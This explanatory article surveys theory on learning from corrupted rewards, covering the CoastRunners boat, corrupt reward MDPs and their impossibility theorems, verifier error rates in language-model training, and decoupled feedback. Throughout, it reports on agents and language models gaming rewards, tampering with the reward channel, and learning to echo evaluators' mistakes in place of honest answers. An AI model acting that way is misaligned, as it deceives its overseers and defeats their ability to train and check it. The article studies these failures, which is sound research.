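# Theoretical limits on learning from corrupted or perturbed rewards

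## True reward, observed reward and how the two come apart

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher rewards. Designers choose a reward to represent what they want done, and the method works for them only as far as the reward reflects that goal. The reward is often a poor measure of the goal because sensors break, test suites miss bugs, human graders make mistakes, or a scoring rule that looked reasonable rewards the wrong behaviour.

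Researchers have studied whether a learner can still find good behaviour when the reward is sometimes wrong. Some of the theoretical results are impossibility proofs, and others are algorithms with guarantees that hold for certain kinds of error. The question has become more practical since AI companies began training language models on the verdicts of automatic checkers, which also make mistakes. The theory and language model training share much of their vocabulary, and the example of a racing boat in a video game can introduce most of it.

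### A boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and never finished, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

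The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states (where the boat is, which way it points, which targets are standing), a set of actions (steering and speed), and a starting state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. A reward function gives the number the learner receives at each step. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions. The learner tries to find a policy that collects a large total reward, usually without knowing the transition probabilities or the reward function beforehand. In an MDP with a single state, called a bandit problem after the slot machine, the learner faces the same options at every step.

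Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) include a smaller version of the race in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments on boards of a few dozen squares. The boat moves along a ring of eight squares, four of which carry an arrow pointing clockwise. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives the rules: each move gives a reward of −1, and entering an arrow square in the direction of its arrow adds 3. A full lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, so it earns 12 − 8 = 4. If the boat instead repeatedly steps onto one arrow square and back off, each pair of moves earns 3 − 2 = 1, so eight moves also earn 4. The learner therefore receives the same reward from both policies, although only the first takes the boat around the track.

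Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave this board to language models as text, with 50 moves per episode and no description of the goal. They also recorded a hidden score for clockwise progress. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove laps, with an average reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42, close to the 25 and 50 that perfect laps would give. GPT-5-mini fell into the two-square loop, with an average reward of 9.43 and a hidden score of 12.66. It gained nothing by looping, since it scored lower than Qwen on both measures, and this weakens the result as evidence of exploitation. Their training runs on smaller models provide more direct evidence, because training directly on the visible reward raised that reward while the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell.

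### Two rewards instead of one

The true reward is the one the designers intend, and the observed reward is the one the learner receives and trains on. The reward channel is everything that turns an outcome into an observed reward, including sensors, code, tests, and human or model graders. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) extends the MDP framework with a function that maps the true reward in each state to the observed one. A state where the two differ is called corrupt. In the boat example, the two rewards agree over most of the course but differ in the lagoon, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero.

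CoastRunners counted its targets correctly, so one might object that "corruption" is the wrong word for a badly chosen score. DeepMind (2020) describes the same boat without using the word. It treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, a bonus meant to help the agent reach the goal, and says the bonus changed which policy was optimal. The choice of words matters little for the theory, because a learner that receives a high reward in the lagoon has the same data whether the cause is a design error or a broken sensor. Under either description, a better optimiser would not have helped, because circling was the better policy for the reward the game gave.

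The true reward is usually not written down. Leike and colleagues could compute a hidden score because they built the boards. They note that in real applications, only the behaviour the designer wants defines the true reward, and even the designer has no direct access to it. For the boat, it could be the finishing position or the finishing time, depending on what the designers had in mind.

### Regret

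Theorists measure a learner's failure by its regret: how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would have collected. Write $G_t(\pi)$ for the expected total true reward of policy $\pi$ up to time $t$, from a fixed starting state. Then

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,t)=\max_{\pi'}G_t(\pi')-G_t(\pi).$$

Everitt and colleagues define regret using true rewards, so a learner that sees only observed rewards cannot in general compute its own regret. If true reward on the small board is net clockwise progress, laps earn 1 per move and the two-square loop earns 0 on average. A boat that loops from the start therefore has a regret of about $t$ after $t$ moves. This regret is linear because the average loss per move stays constant.

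Regret is sublinear if $\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,t)/t$ goes to zero as $t$ grows. For example, if regret grows like $10\sqrt{t}$, the learner has lost 1,000 units of reward after 10,000 moves, or 0.1 per move. After a million moves it has lost 10,000 units, or 0.01 per move. Sublinear regret therefore means that the learner's average true reward approaches that of the best policy. The learner may still blunder, as long as the blunders take up a shrinking share of the run.

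A boat programmed to always go clockwise has no regret on this board even though it has learned nothing, but its regret would grow linearly with time on a board whose designers wanted anticlockwise laps. Many results therefore concern worst-case regret, the largest regret over a class of environments the learner might face.

### What the error depends on

The mildest kind of corruption is random error. If the errors average zero, the mean of $n$ observed rewards from the same state has an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred observations cut it to about a tenth, and the noise only slows learning. Random errors can also be biased. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) studies rewards that flip from one value to another with fixed probabilities. If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, an error on a true 0 can only raise it, so averaging converges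 to the wrong value. The flip probabilities are the same in every state, however, so the same rule determines the distortion throughout.

Corruption that depends on the state or the response has no such regularity. The lagoon is one example. Everitt and colleagues imagine another, in which a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Every visit to the shower gives the same wrong reading, so more data makes the learner more confident in its mistake. A learner that seeks high readings will also gather most of its data there.

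An adversary may also choose the errors. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, are motivated by click fraud, in which bots run searches that bring up a rival's advertisement and then do not click on it, so that it looks unpopular. Their adversary can adapt to everything that has happened so far, but the total amount by which it alters rewards over the whole run is capped by a corruption budget $C$. It can therefore shift the average of $n$ readings by at most $C/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. But many learners, including standard bandit algorithms, try every option for a while and then drop those that do poorly. An adversary that spoils the early trials can make such a learner permanently drop the best option.

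Finally, the error can depend on what the learner does to the reward channel. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set the score directly. They distinguish tampering from gaming, in which the agent exploits the scoring rule without changing it, as the boat in the lagoon did. The distinction is less firm mathematically, because the condition of the scoring program can be treated as part of the state, which makes tampering one more way of reaching a corrupt state. But tampering changes the practical problem, because which corrupt states the learner can reach now depends on how capable it is.

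### Verifiers and their two error rates

Language-model training often has a simpler shape than a boat race: the prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, and the episode ends there. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced, a program or a second model, the verifier, marks each response right (1) or wrong (0). DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a well-known instance, in which the verifier compared final answers to mathematics problems with the known answers and ran code against test cases. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to one prompt (16 in the case of DeepSeek-R1), collects their observed rewards $\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_G$, and gives each response an advantage,

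$$A_i=\frac{\hat r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(\hat r_1,\dots,\hat r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If a perfect verifier marks 4 of 16 responses right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 responses get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

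A verifier can fail in two directions. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of right responses it rejects. Write $r$ for the true reward and $\hat r$ for the observed one, both 0 or 1:

$$\mathrm{FPR}=P(\hat r=1\mid r=0),\qquad \mathrm{FNR}=P(\hat r=0\mid r=1).$$

The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is simply the probability that it is 1. A wrong response therefore receives FPR on average, and a right one receives 1 − FNR. The distance between these averages is

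$$J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR},$$

which statisticians know as Youden's index. Start from FPR, add $J$ if the response is right, and both cases fit in one line:

$$E[\hat r\mid r]=\mathrm{FPR}+J\,r.$$

The verifier is perfect when $J=1$, accepts right and wrong responses equally often when $J=0$, and accepts wrong responses more often than right ones when $J<0$. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) can therefore build its account of training over time around the sign of $J$.

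When FPR = 0.2 and FNR = 0.3, $J=0.5$. Wrong responses then receive an average reward of 0.2 and right ones 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. This gap is half of what a perfect verifier would give. On the earlier prompt, where a quarter of the responses are right, the average observed reward is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.325. Right responses are therefore 0.375 above the mean and wrong ones 0.125 below it, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 under a perfect verifier. For a given $J$, the false-positive rate doesn't affect these differences, because it raises the expected reward of every response equally. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the ratio slightly. The noisy rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.468, so in a large group the advantages shrink to about 46 percent of their clean size instead of 50.

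A $J$ of about one half has been measured in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that one language-model verifier accepted 33.6 percent of wrong responses and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, which gives $J\approx0.50$. A rule-based checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong responses and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones, which gives a $J$ of about 0.90.

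The identity holds for every response only if errors depend only on whether the response is right. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call such errors random and contrast them with systematic errors, which depend on the prompt and the response. Suppose a verifier's only error is to accept any wrong response containing a particular odd word, and one wrong response in a hundred contains it. Then FPR is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99, so the verifier is excellent by these numbers. Yet a wrong response with the word always earns 1, the same as a right one. The identity still holds on average over all wrong responses, but it is badly off for those containing the word, and if training makes the word more common, the false-positive rate rises too.

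The eight cases make different assumptions about the corruption. The first assumes nothing about it. The second assumes that feedback about a state comes from more than one place, and the third that few of the high-scoring options are corrupt. In the fourth, rewards are flipped at random at known rates, and in the fifth, an adversary with a limited budget corrupts them. In the sixth, the feedback consists of human preference comparisons, some share of which is false. The last two cases involve verifier errors, which depend only on whether a response is right in the seventh case and which a language model can learn to trigger in the eighth.

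## The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards

If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no learning method does much better than any other in the worst case. Everitt and colleagues prove this and call it a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results of that name about optimisation. Their second negative theorem probably matters more in practice, because two wrong rewards are enough to cause the failure.

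### The corrupt reward MDP

A corrupt reward MDP (CRMDP) is an ordinary MDP with a corruption function added:

$$\mu=\langle \mathcal S,\mathcal A,\mathcal R,T,R,C\rangle.$$

The sets of states $\mathcal S$, actions $\mathcal A$ and possible rewards $\mathcal R$ are finite, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1. $T$ gives the transition probabilities, $R$ is the true reward function and $C$ is the corruption function. The observed reward in state $s$ is

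$$\hat R(s)=C_s(R(s)).$$

The function $C$ here is unrelated to the corruption budget, which is also written $C$. In an uncorrupted state, $C_s$ leaves every reward unchanged. In the household robot's shower, $C_s(r)=1$ for every $r$.

The corruption function stays fixed over time, and the learner always observes its true state. Rewards depend only on the state, which loses no generality because a state can record the action that led to it.

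The learner does not know which CRMDP it faces. It knows at most a class $\mathcal M$ of candidates, built from all the transition functions, true reward functions and corruption functions that it has to reckon with. A policy here is any rule, possibly a random one, that chooses the next action from the history of states, actions and observed rewards. Every learning algorithm is a policy in this sense. Its worst-case regret over the class is

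$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)=\max_{\mu\in\mathcal M}\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,t).$$

### Theorem 11 and the mirror world

Suppose that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function. Theorem 11 then states that for every policy $\pi$, every starting state and every length of run $t$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,t).$$

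The maximum on the right is the worst-case regret of the worst policy there is. The cleverest learning algorithm can at best halve it.

The proof pairs each environment $\mu$ with a mirror image $\mu^-$. The mirror has the same states and transitions, but its true rewards are upside down, and its corruption function turns them back before use:

$$R^-(s)=1-R(s),\qquad C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x).$$

Even spacing makes $1-R(s)$ one of the permitted rewards, and the class contains all functions, so the mirror belongs to the class too. Its observed reward in state $s$ is

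$$C^-_s(R^-(s))=C_s\big(1-(1-R(s))\big)=C_s(R(s)),$$

exactly as in $\mu$. The learner sees the same readings in both worlds, so every observed history has the same probability in both, and the learner behaves the same way. But a step that earns a true reward of $r$ in one world earns $1-r$ in the other. If $G$ is the total true reward that the policy expects to collect over $t$ steps in $\mu$, it collects $t-G$ in the mirror.

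Now let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy can collect in $\mu$. The best policy in the mirror is the one that does worst in $\mu$, and it collects $t-m$. Adding the policy's regrets in the two worlds gives

$$(M-G)+\big((t-m)-(t-G)\big)=M-m.$$

The sum does not depend on $G$, so it is the same for every policy, and at least one of the two regrets must be $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy in $\mu$, choosing the $\mu$ that maximizes it gives the theorem.

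The proof uses only one environment and its mirror, not the full set of corruption functions that the theorem assumes. The bound therefore holds even if the designer allows just two possibilities: every reading is right, or every reading is inverted. The proof fails if the designer rules out the mirror.

A two-state example illustrates the theorem. The learner can stay in its current state or move freely to the other, and it observes a reward of 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. Let $x$ be the fraction of time it spends in state 2.

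| | State 1 | State 2 | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0 | 1 | |
| True reward if the readings are right | 0 | 1 | $1-x$ |
| True reward if the readings are inverted | 1 | 0 | $x$ |

A learner that trusts the readings completely sets $x=1$, which loses nothing in the first world but a full unit per step in the second. Distrusting them completely ($x=0$) reverses these losses. The larger of the two losses is smallest at $x=\tfrac12$, where a learner choosing by coin toss loses half a unit per step in both worlds. The worst policy loses a full unit per step, so random choice attains the theorem's bound exactly. Everitt and colleagues can therefore conclude that without some assumption about the corruption, no agent outperforms a random one.

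Counting the possible worlds shows why data don't help here. If rewards can only be 0 or 1, each state has four possible corruption functions, so the two states have 16 combinations. There are also four possible true reward functions, which makes 64 worlds. Sixteen of these worlds produce the readings (0, 1), four for each true reward function. A learner that starts out thinking all 64 equally likely therefore learns nothing about the true rewards from visiting both states. Everitt and colleagues call the theorem unsurprising, since a class that allows every corruption function leaves no connection between what the learner observes and what the designers want.

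### Theorem 16: two corrupt states are enough

The obvious reply to the theorem is that real reward channels are mostly right. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of errors but not their size. Assuming that all errors are small would rule out every example that motivated the theory, such as the lagoon. Their limited-corruption assumption is that the designers have made certain states safe, so that the observed reward there is always correct, and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The safe states might be those in which a robot is back in the laboratory that built it.

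They add a second assumption, that the environment is easy, which has three parts:

- The learner can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, so there are no traps.
- In every state some action keeps the learner where it is.
- For every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of them are therefore worth 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth are worth 0.9 or more.

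The last part rules out an environment in which the only good state is corrupt and looks worthless, since a learner could not be faulted for missing it. The authors concede that the ability to stay put is rare outside bandits and toy problems, but they want a negative result, and failure in an easy environment is stronger evidence of a limit than failure in a hard one. They do not assume that any safe state has a high reward, because a learner could then settle there.

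Theorem 16 concerns two idealised agents, each of which starts with a prior, that is, a probability for every CRMDP in the class. The RL agent maximises the observed reward it expects. The CR agent maximises the true reward it expects. It knows that readings may be corrupt, uses them only as evidence, and has no interest in a high reading for its own sake. The theorem states that, for any number $n\ge2$ of risky states, some class of CRMDPs satisfies both assumptions with only two corrupt states and yet leaves both agents with

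$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac1t\,\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,t)=1-\frac1n.$$

With $n=100$, the learner can go from any state straight to any of the hundred risky states, or stay where it is. The observed rewards are 0.01 in state 1, 0.02 in state 2, and so on up to 1.00 in state 100. Any safe states have a true reward of 0.01 and are of no use. The RL agent explores, finds state 100 and stays there.

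One world in the class is consistent with all these readings but has the true rewards of states 1 and 100 swapped, so state 1 is worth 1.00 and state 100 is worth 0.01. The other 98 readings are correct, and good states are as common as before because the swap only reorders the true rewards. In this world the RL agent earns 0.01 per step, while the optimal policy would earn 1.00 in state 1. The agent's long-run average loss is therefore 0.99 per step, since the effect of early exploration vanishes in the average.

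The CR agent's failure is less expected. After visiting every state once, it has all the evidence it will ever get, because returning to state 100 produces the same reading and no other state provides information about state 100. Its choice therefore depends on its prior. If the prior treats most readings as correct, the agent goes to state 100 and fails as the RL agent does. If the prior instead treats a perfect score as suspect, the agent may choose state 99, which reads 0.99, but the class contains a world in which state 99 is worth 0.01 and state 1 is again worth 1.00. A prior that favours the lowest reading also fails, because state 1 is worth only 0.01 in the world where nothing is corrupt. Whichever state the agent chooses, there is a world in the class where it loses 0.99 reward per step.

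This argument works only if the agent settles on a state, so the theorem requires that, for at least one complete set of readings, the CR agent's prior gives one state a strictly higher expected true reward than all the others. A very uniform prior can fail this condition by leaving states tied. Everitt and colleagues point out that such priors are exceptional, in the sense that the priors satisfying the condition have measure one among all priors. The RL agent needs no such condition, because the construction gives only one state the top reading. They go on to study two remedies, choosing at random among high-scoring states and learning about a state from somewhere else, each of which targets a step of this argument.

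A small experiment also tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. On a board of 25 squares, one square had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and another had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, the algorithm's observed reward, averaged over 100 runs, was 0.92, while its true reward was less than 0.01. Increasing the number of good squares to four made no real difference.

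### How far the two theorems reach

Both theorems concern the worst case, which in the 100-state example depends on a specific pair of states having their rewards swapped. If the pair were instead chosen at random, it would include state 100 only one time in fifty, and state 100's true reward in those cases would average 0.50. An agent that stayed in state 100 would then lose about 0.01 per step on average, compared with 0.99 in the theorem. The number of errors is the same in both calculations, so the difference in loss comes entirely from which states the errors affect.

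A learner that seeks high observed rewards does not encounter errors at random. In the boat race, the agent ended up in the lagoon because searching for a high observed reward is partly a search for states where the observed reward is too high. This happened even though nobody put the lagoon there to defeat a learning algorithm. The worst case is therefore a poor guide to scattered sensor faults under weak optimisation, but a better guide to what a strong optimiser does with a flawed score.

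Theorem 11 also depends on the possibility of total inversion, which people can often rule out. The two verifiers from Gupta and Joshi's survey had a clearly positive $J$, whereas an inverted verifier would have a negative one. Researchers could measure this only because they had the correct answers from another source, and the learner in the theorem has no such evidence. However, a good average does not rule out the problem in Theorem 16. In the swapped world, 98 out of 100 readings are correct, and a good average can likewise hide the flaw in the verifier that one odd word can fool.

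The theorems are about what a learner can infer, not how gradient descent behaves. Theorem 11 covers gradient descent because it covers every policy, but it only establishes that the method does badly in one of two worlds. Theorem 16 describes agents that explore everything and then optimise exactly. In simple settings, Q-learning with a table of values converges to the RL agent, but a language model is far from doing so. GRPO can only reinforce responses that the model samples, so a mistake in the verifier that no sampled response triggers has no effect on training. A network also generalises between similar responses, whereas the states in the proof are unrelated. This generalisation could help if correct feedback on ordinary responses carries over to the misjudged ones, or do harm if the error spreads. Everitt and colleagues leave infinite state spaces, where a learner has to generalise,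 as an open problem, along with hidden states and corruption that the agent's own actions can change.

The theorem also assumes that a true reward function exists. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) questions whether a person has one, given that preferences shift over time and feedback is biased. This hardly matters for the answer to a mathematics problem, but it might for advice or companionship. If the designers' wishes change during the interaction, there is no fixed standard against which to measure regret as defined here.

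### Later impossibility results

Later theorems mostly assume narrower, more realistic kinds of corruption instead of allowing any corruption. Several of their proofs still use two possible worlds that produce the same data.

One narrower assumption is that feedback is corrupted only because the people giving it cannot see everything. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), humans compare outcomes they only partly observe. They tend to choose the one that seems better to them, and do so more reliably when the difference seems larger. The learner knows what they can see and how they form beliefs about the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the evaluators recognise outcome b but cannot distinguish a from c. If they consider a and c equally likely whenever they see the ambiguous observation, they value it at 0.5 whether a is worth 0 and c is worth 1 or the reverse. Opposite rankings of a and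 c can therefore produce the same feedback, even though the evaluators are sincere. Because rewards are unbounded in this setting, some reward function consistent with the feedback ranks a above everything else, even if a is actually the worst outcome.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, confines the trouble to a subset of prompts. Prompts arrive independently from a fixed distribution, and a share $\alpha$ of them are hard. Two worlds have the same true rewards on the easy prompts and different ones on the hard prompts, and $\gamma$ is the average loss from using the policy that suits the wrong world. The learner may request up to $n$ labels, each of which names the better of two responses. On easy prompts the label is a coin toss. On hard prompts it favours the truly better response with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in one world and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in the other.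 The share $\alpha$ and the bias $\varepsilon$ are constant. Under these assumptions Gaikwad derives a lower bound on the loss in the less favourable world:

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\exp\big(-n\,\alpha\,\kappa(\varepsilon)\big),\qquad \kappa(\varepsilon)=4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{artanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about $0.17\gamma$ after 100 labels and $0.004\gamma$ after 1,000. Because the bound shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, a learner with enough labels can overcome the gap, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". A second theorem shows that a learner with an oracle that identifies the hard prompts can bring its loss below any target $\eta$ after drawing about $\frac{1}{2\alpha\varepsilon^2}\log(\gamma/\eta)$ prompts. For $\eta=\gamma/100$, that is about 4,600 prompts, of which about 230 are hard and need a label.

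The definitions and the proofs are inconsistent, however. Suppose a hard prompt has two responses, where the first is better in one world and the second is better in the other. By the stated rule, the label favours the first response with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in the world where it is better. In the other world, the label favours the second response with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$, and so it again favours the first with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. The labels therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and the oracle is useless however many labels it provides. The argument of Theorem 11 then gives a permanent loss of at least $\gamma/2$ when the two worlds are exact opposites on the hard prompts. The proofs instead assume that the label distributions differ and, in the second theorem, that a majority vote picks the right world. Both assumptions require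 labels to favour the truly better response with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in both worlds, which is ordinary noise without systematic bias. So the decaying bound applies to noisy labels, while the biased labels that are the paper's subject lead to the permanent loss of Theorem 11.

Even when all the feedback in training is correct, it can leave open what a system has learned to do. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how to train an AI system to report what it believes about facts that its evaluators cannot check. In one example, a system labels code as correct or faulty, and an engineer marks its answers. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss subtle faults in code written to deceive. Reporting whether the code is correct and predicting what the engineer would say therefore earn the same reward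 throughout training, and they differ only on the deceptive code. The theorem assumes that the evaluator rewards whatever agrees with its own best guess, that these guesses are always right in training but sometimes wrong elsewhere, and that the training method is indifferent between all agents that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an agent that predicts the evaluator. This means the method cannot guarantee an honest agent, but the theorem does not say how likely one is. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, and whether gradient descent satisfies it is an empirical question. The theorem also might not apply to a method that inspected the system's internal workings as well as its answers.

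Some results concern a weaker kind of failure, called hackability. Skalse and colleagues (2022) called two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates and extends, covers any set of policies that includes, around some policy, all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, two reward functions can avoid being hackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them assigns all policies the same value. A small change to one state's reward can therefore be enough to make two reward functions hackable. In an example with three states, the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the observed rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1. Staying in the middle state has a true value of 0.5 and an observed value of 0.6, while spending 55 percent of the time in the best state and the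 rest in the worst has a value of 0.55 on both measures. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But both are highest for staying in the best state, so a learner that fully optimised the observed reward would have no regret.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, for a finite set of policies, every reward function has an imperfect substitute that is not hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from that theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on a single line. The same paper proves that, on large policy sets, errors in a learner's model of the environment's transitions lead it to rank some policies in the reverse of their true order. It also proves that restricting the policies to a finite set does not guarantee an imperfect model without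 such reversals.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". It assumes that the true reward is bounded and that a family of distributions shifts towards higher scores as a single parameter, the strength of optimisation, increases. Under these assumptions, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. Since it can improve throughout, the theorem does not show that reward hacking is inevitable in the ordinary sense.

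*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies false feedback from labelers who have a reason to lie. An algorithm is strategyproof if no labeler can get a policy they like better by misreporting their preferences. Any strategyproof algorithm with $k$ labelers has a worst-case expected suboptimality of at least $(k-1)/k$, which is 0.5 for two labelers and 0.9 for ten. The proof shows that a better algorithm could be turned into a voting rule that is impossible under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on strategic voting. The bound equals the fraction of labelers who are ignored when one labeler decides everything. It comes from conflict between the labelers, so a more accurate reward channel would not remove it.

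Learning can succeed despite some mistaken assumptions about feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Skalse and Abate on learners that infer a reward function from someone's behaviour. A learner that assumes the person always acts optimally tolerates no error in that assumption, but one that assumes the person is more likely to choose an action the better it is tolerates a fair range of errors.

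### What language-model training adds

The learner in Theorem 11 starts with no information about what its designers want, and the reward is its only evidence. A language model starts reinforcement learning after pretraining on an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people like, praise and complain about. The household robot cannot tell from its reward readings whether its owners would rather have a cake or a robot in the shower, but a model pretrained on text about kitchens could make a fair guess, using evidence that did not come through the reward sensor. Everitt and colleagues list stories, from news reports to fairy tales, as a source of evidence about human values. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) suggests that models trained largely on human-generated data may start from beliefs close to those of humans. Nayebi treats this as a plausible assumption,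 not a result, and also finds that shared starting beliefs do not by themselves make it feasible for agents with limited computing power to reach agreement.

If pretraining amounts to a good prior, it is still subject to Theorem 16, which holds for almost every prior, but it can make the bad worlds rare in practice. The appendix to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats a learner's inductive bias as a rule that picks one reward function from those that explain the data equally well. In the two-state example, a bias towards trusting the readings picks (0, 1), which is right in one world and wrong in the other. Text about the two states could lead the learner to the right choice. The theorem leaves out such information because its class of environments treats every true reward function as possible. The text's usefulness would depend on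 whether it is informative about the cases the verifier gets wrong. It very likely is for a gross error like the one in the shower example, but a model may be no better than its verifier at detecting a subtle flaw in a long proof or program.

Even a model that can tell when the observed reward is wrong may not act on that information. The CR agent tries to maximise the true reward, but ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards maximising the observed one, as the RL agent does. Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for question answering. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every agent that is optimal for the training reward under all conditions gives the evaluator's answers, including the wrong ones, no matter how much information it has. Their proof assumes that the answer affects nothing except the reward, that the best policy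 varies with the circumstances, and that agent and evaluator describe the world with the same variables. Mistakes that the agent cannot predict are less harmful, since the honest answer may still have the highest expected reward.

Language-model training stops far short of that kind of optimality. It starts from a model whose responses are mostly sensible and moves it some distance towards whatever the verifier accepts. How much of its pretrained judgement the model keeps depends on how far training moves it, which is the argument for using a KL penalty to limit that movement.

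## Decoupled feedback, or checking a reward from more than one place

Text about kitchens can help the household robot because it gives the robot evidence about the shower from outside the shower. Everitt and colleagues study this kind of feedback in general and call it decoupled. They prove that if a learner can check each state's reward from enough different places, it can find the true reward of every state even though some of its feedback is wrong.

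### Self-observation and its alternative

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner observes the reward of a state only while it is in that state, which Everitt and colleagues call self-observation. This is why neither the robot in the shower nor the learner in state 100 of Theorem 16 could discover its mistake.

With decoupled feedback, a learner in state $s$ receives the name of a randomly drawn state $s'$ and a reading $\hat R_s(s')$ of that state's reward. If the learner cannot observe the reward of $s'$ from $s$, the reading is blank, written #. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which every reading is blank except the one for the learner's own state. A state now counts as corrupt if any non-blank reading the learner gets there differs from the true reward of the state it describes.

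The no-free-lunch theorem still applies here, because a learner cannot distinguish a world without corruption from one in which every place gives the same wrong readings. Everitt and colleagues therefore adapt their limited-corruption assumption so that readings in the safe states are always correct or blank, and at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt.

Their smallest example has two states, possible rewards of 0 and 1, and at most one corrupt state. Each pair in the table lists the rewards of state 1 and state 2.

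| Feedback | Readings in state 1 | Readings in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary | (0, #) | (#, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, both states give the same complete set of readings. Any other true rewards would mean that both states are corrupt, and the learner knows that at most one is, so the readings must be correct. With ordinary feedback, the true rewards could be (0, 1) as observed, (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is corrupt. The learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would require two corrupt states. It would still choose well, because state 2 is at least as good as state 1 in all three remaining cases. But if a third state also read 1, either high reading could be corrupt, and the learner would have to guess between them.

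### Theorems 19 and 20

Theorem 19 gives a general condition for learning the true rewards. Let $O(s')$ be the set of states from which the learner can observe the reward of $s'$. Suppose that the learner can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, and that for every state $s'$ one of these holds:

- $O(s')$ contains a safe state.
- $O(s')$ contains more than $2q$ states.

Then some exploration policy learns the whole true reward function in a finite expected number of steps.

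The proof has two cases. If the learner can observe $s'$ from a safe state, it can trust that reading. Otherwise it takes a majority vote over the readings from all the states in $O(s')$. At most $q$ of these readings are wrong, so at least $q+1$ are right. The right ones all agree because $s'$ has only one true reward, so the true reward wins the vote.

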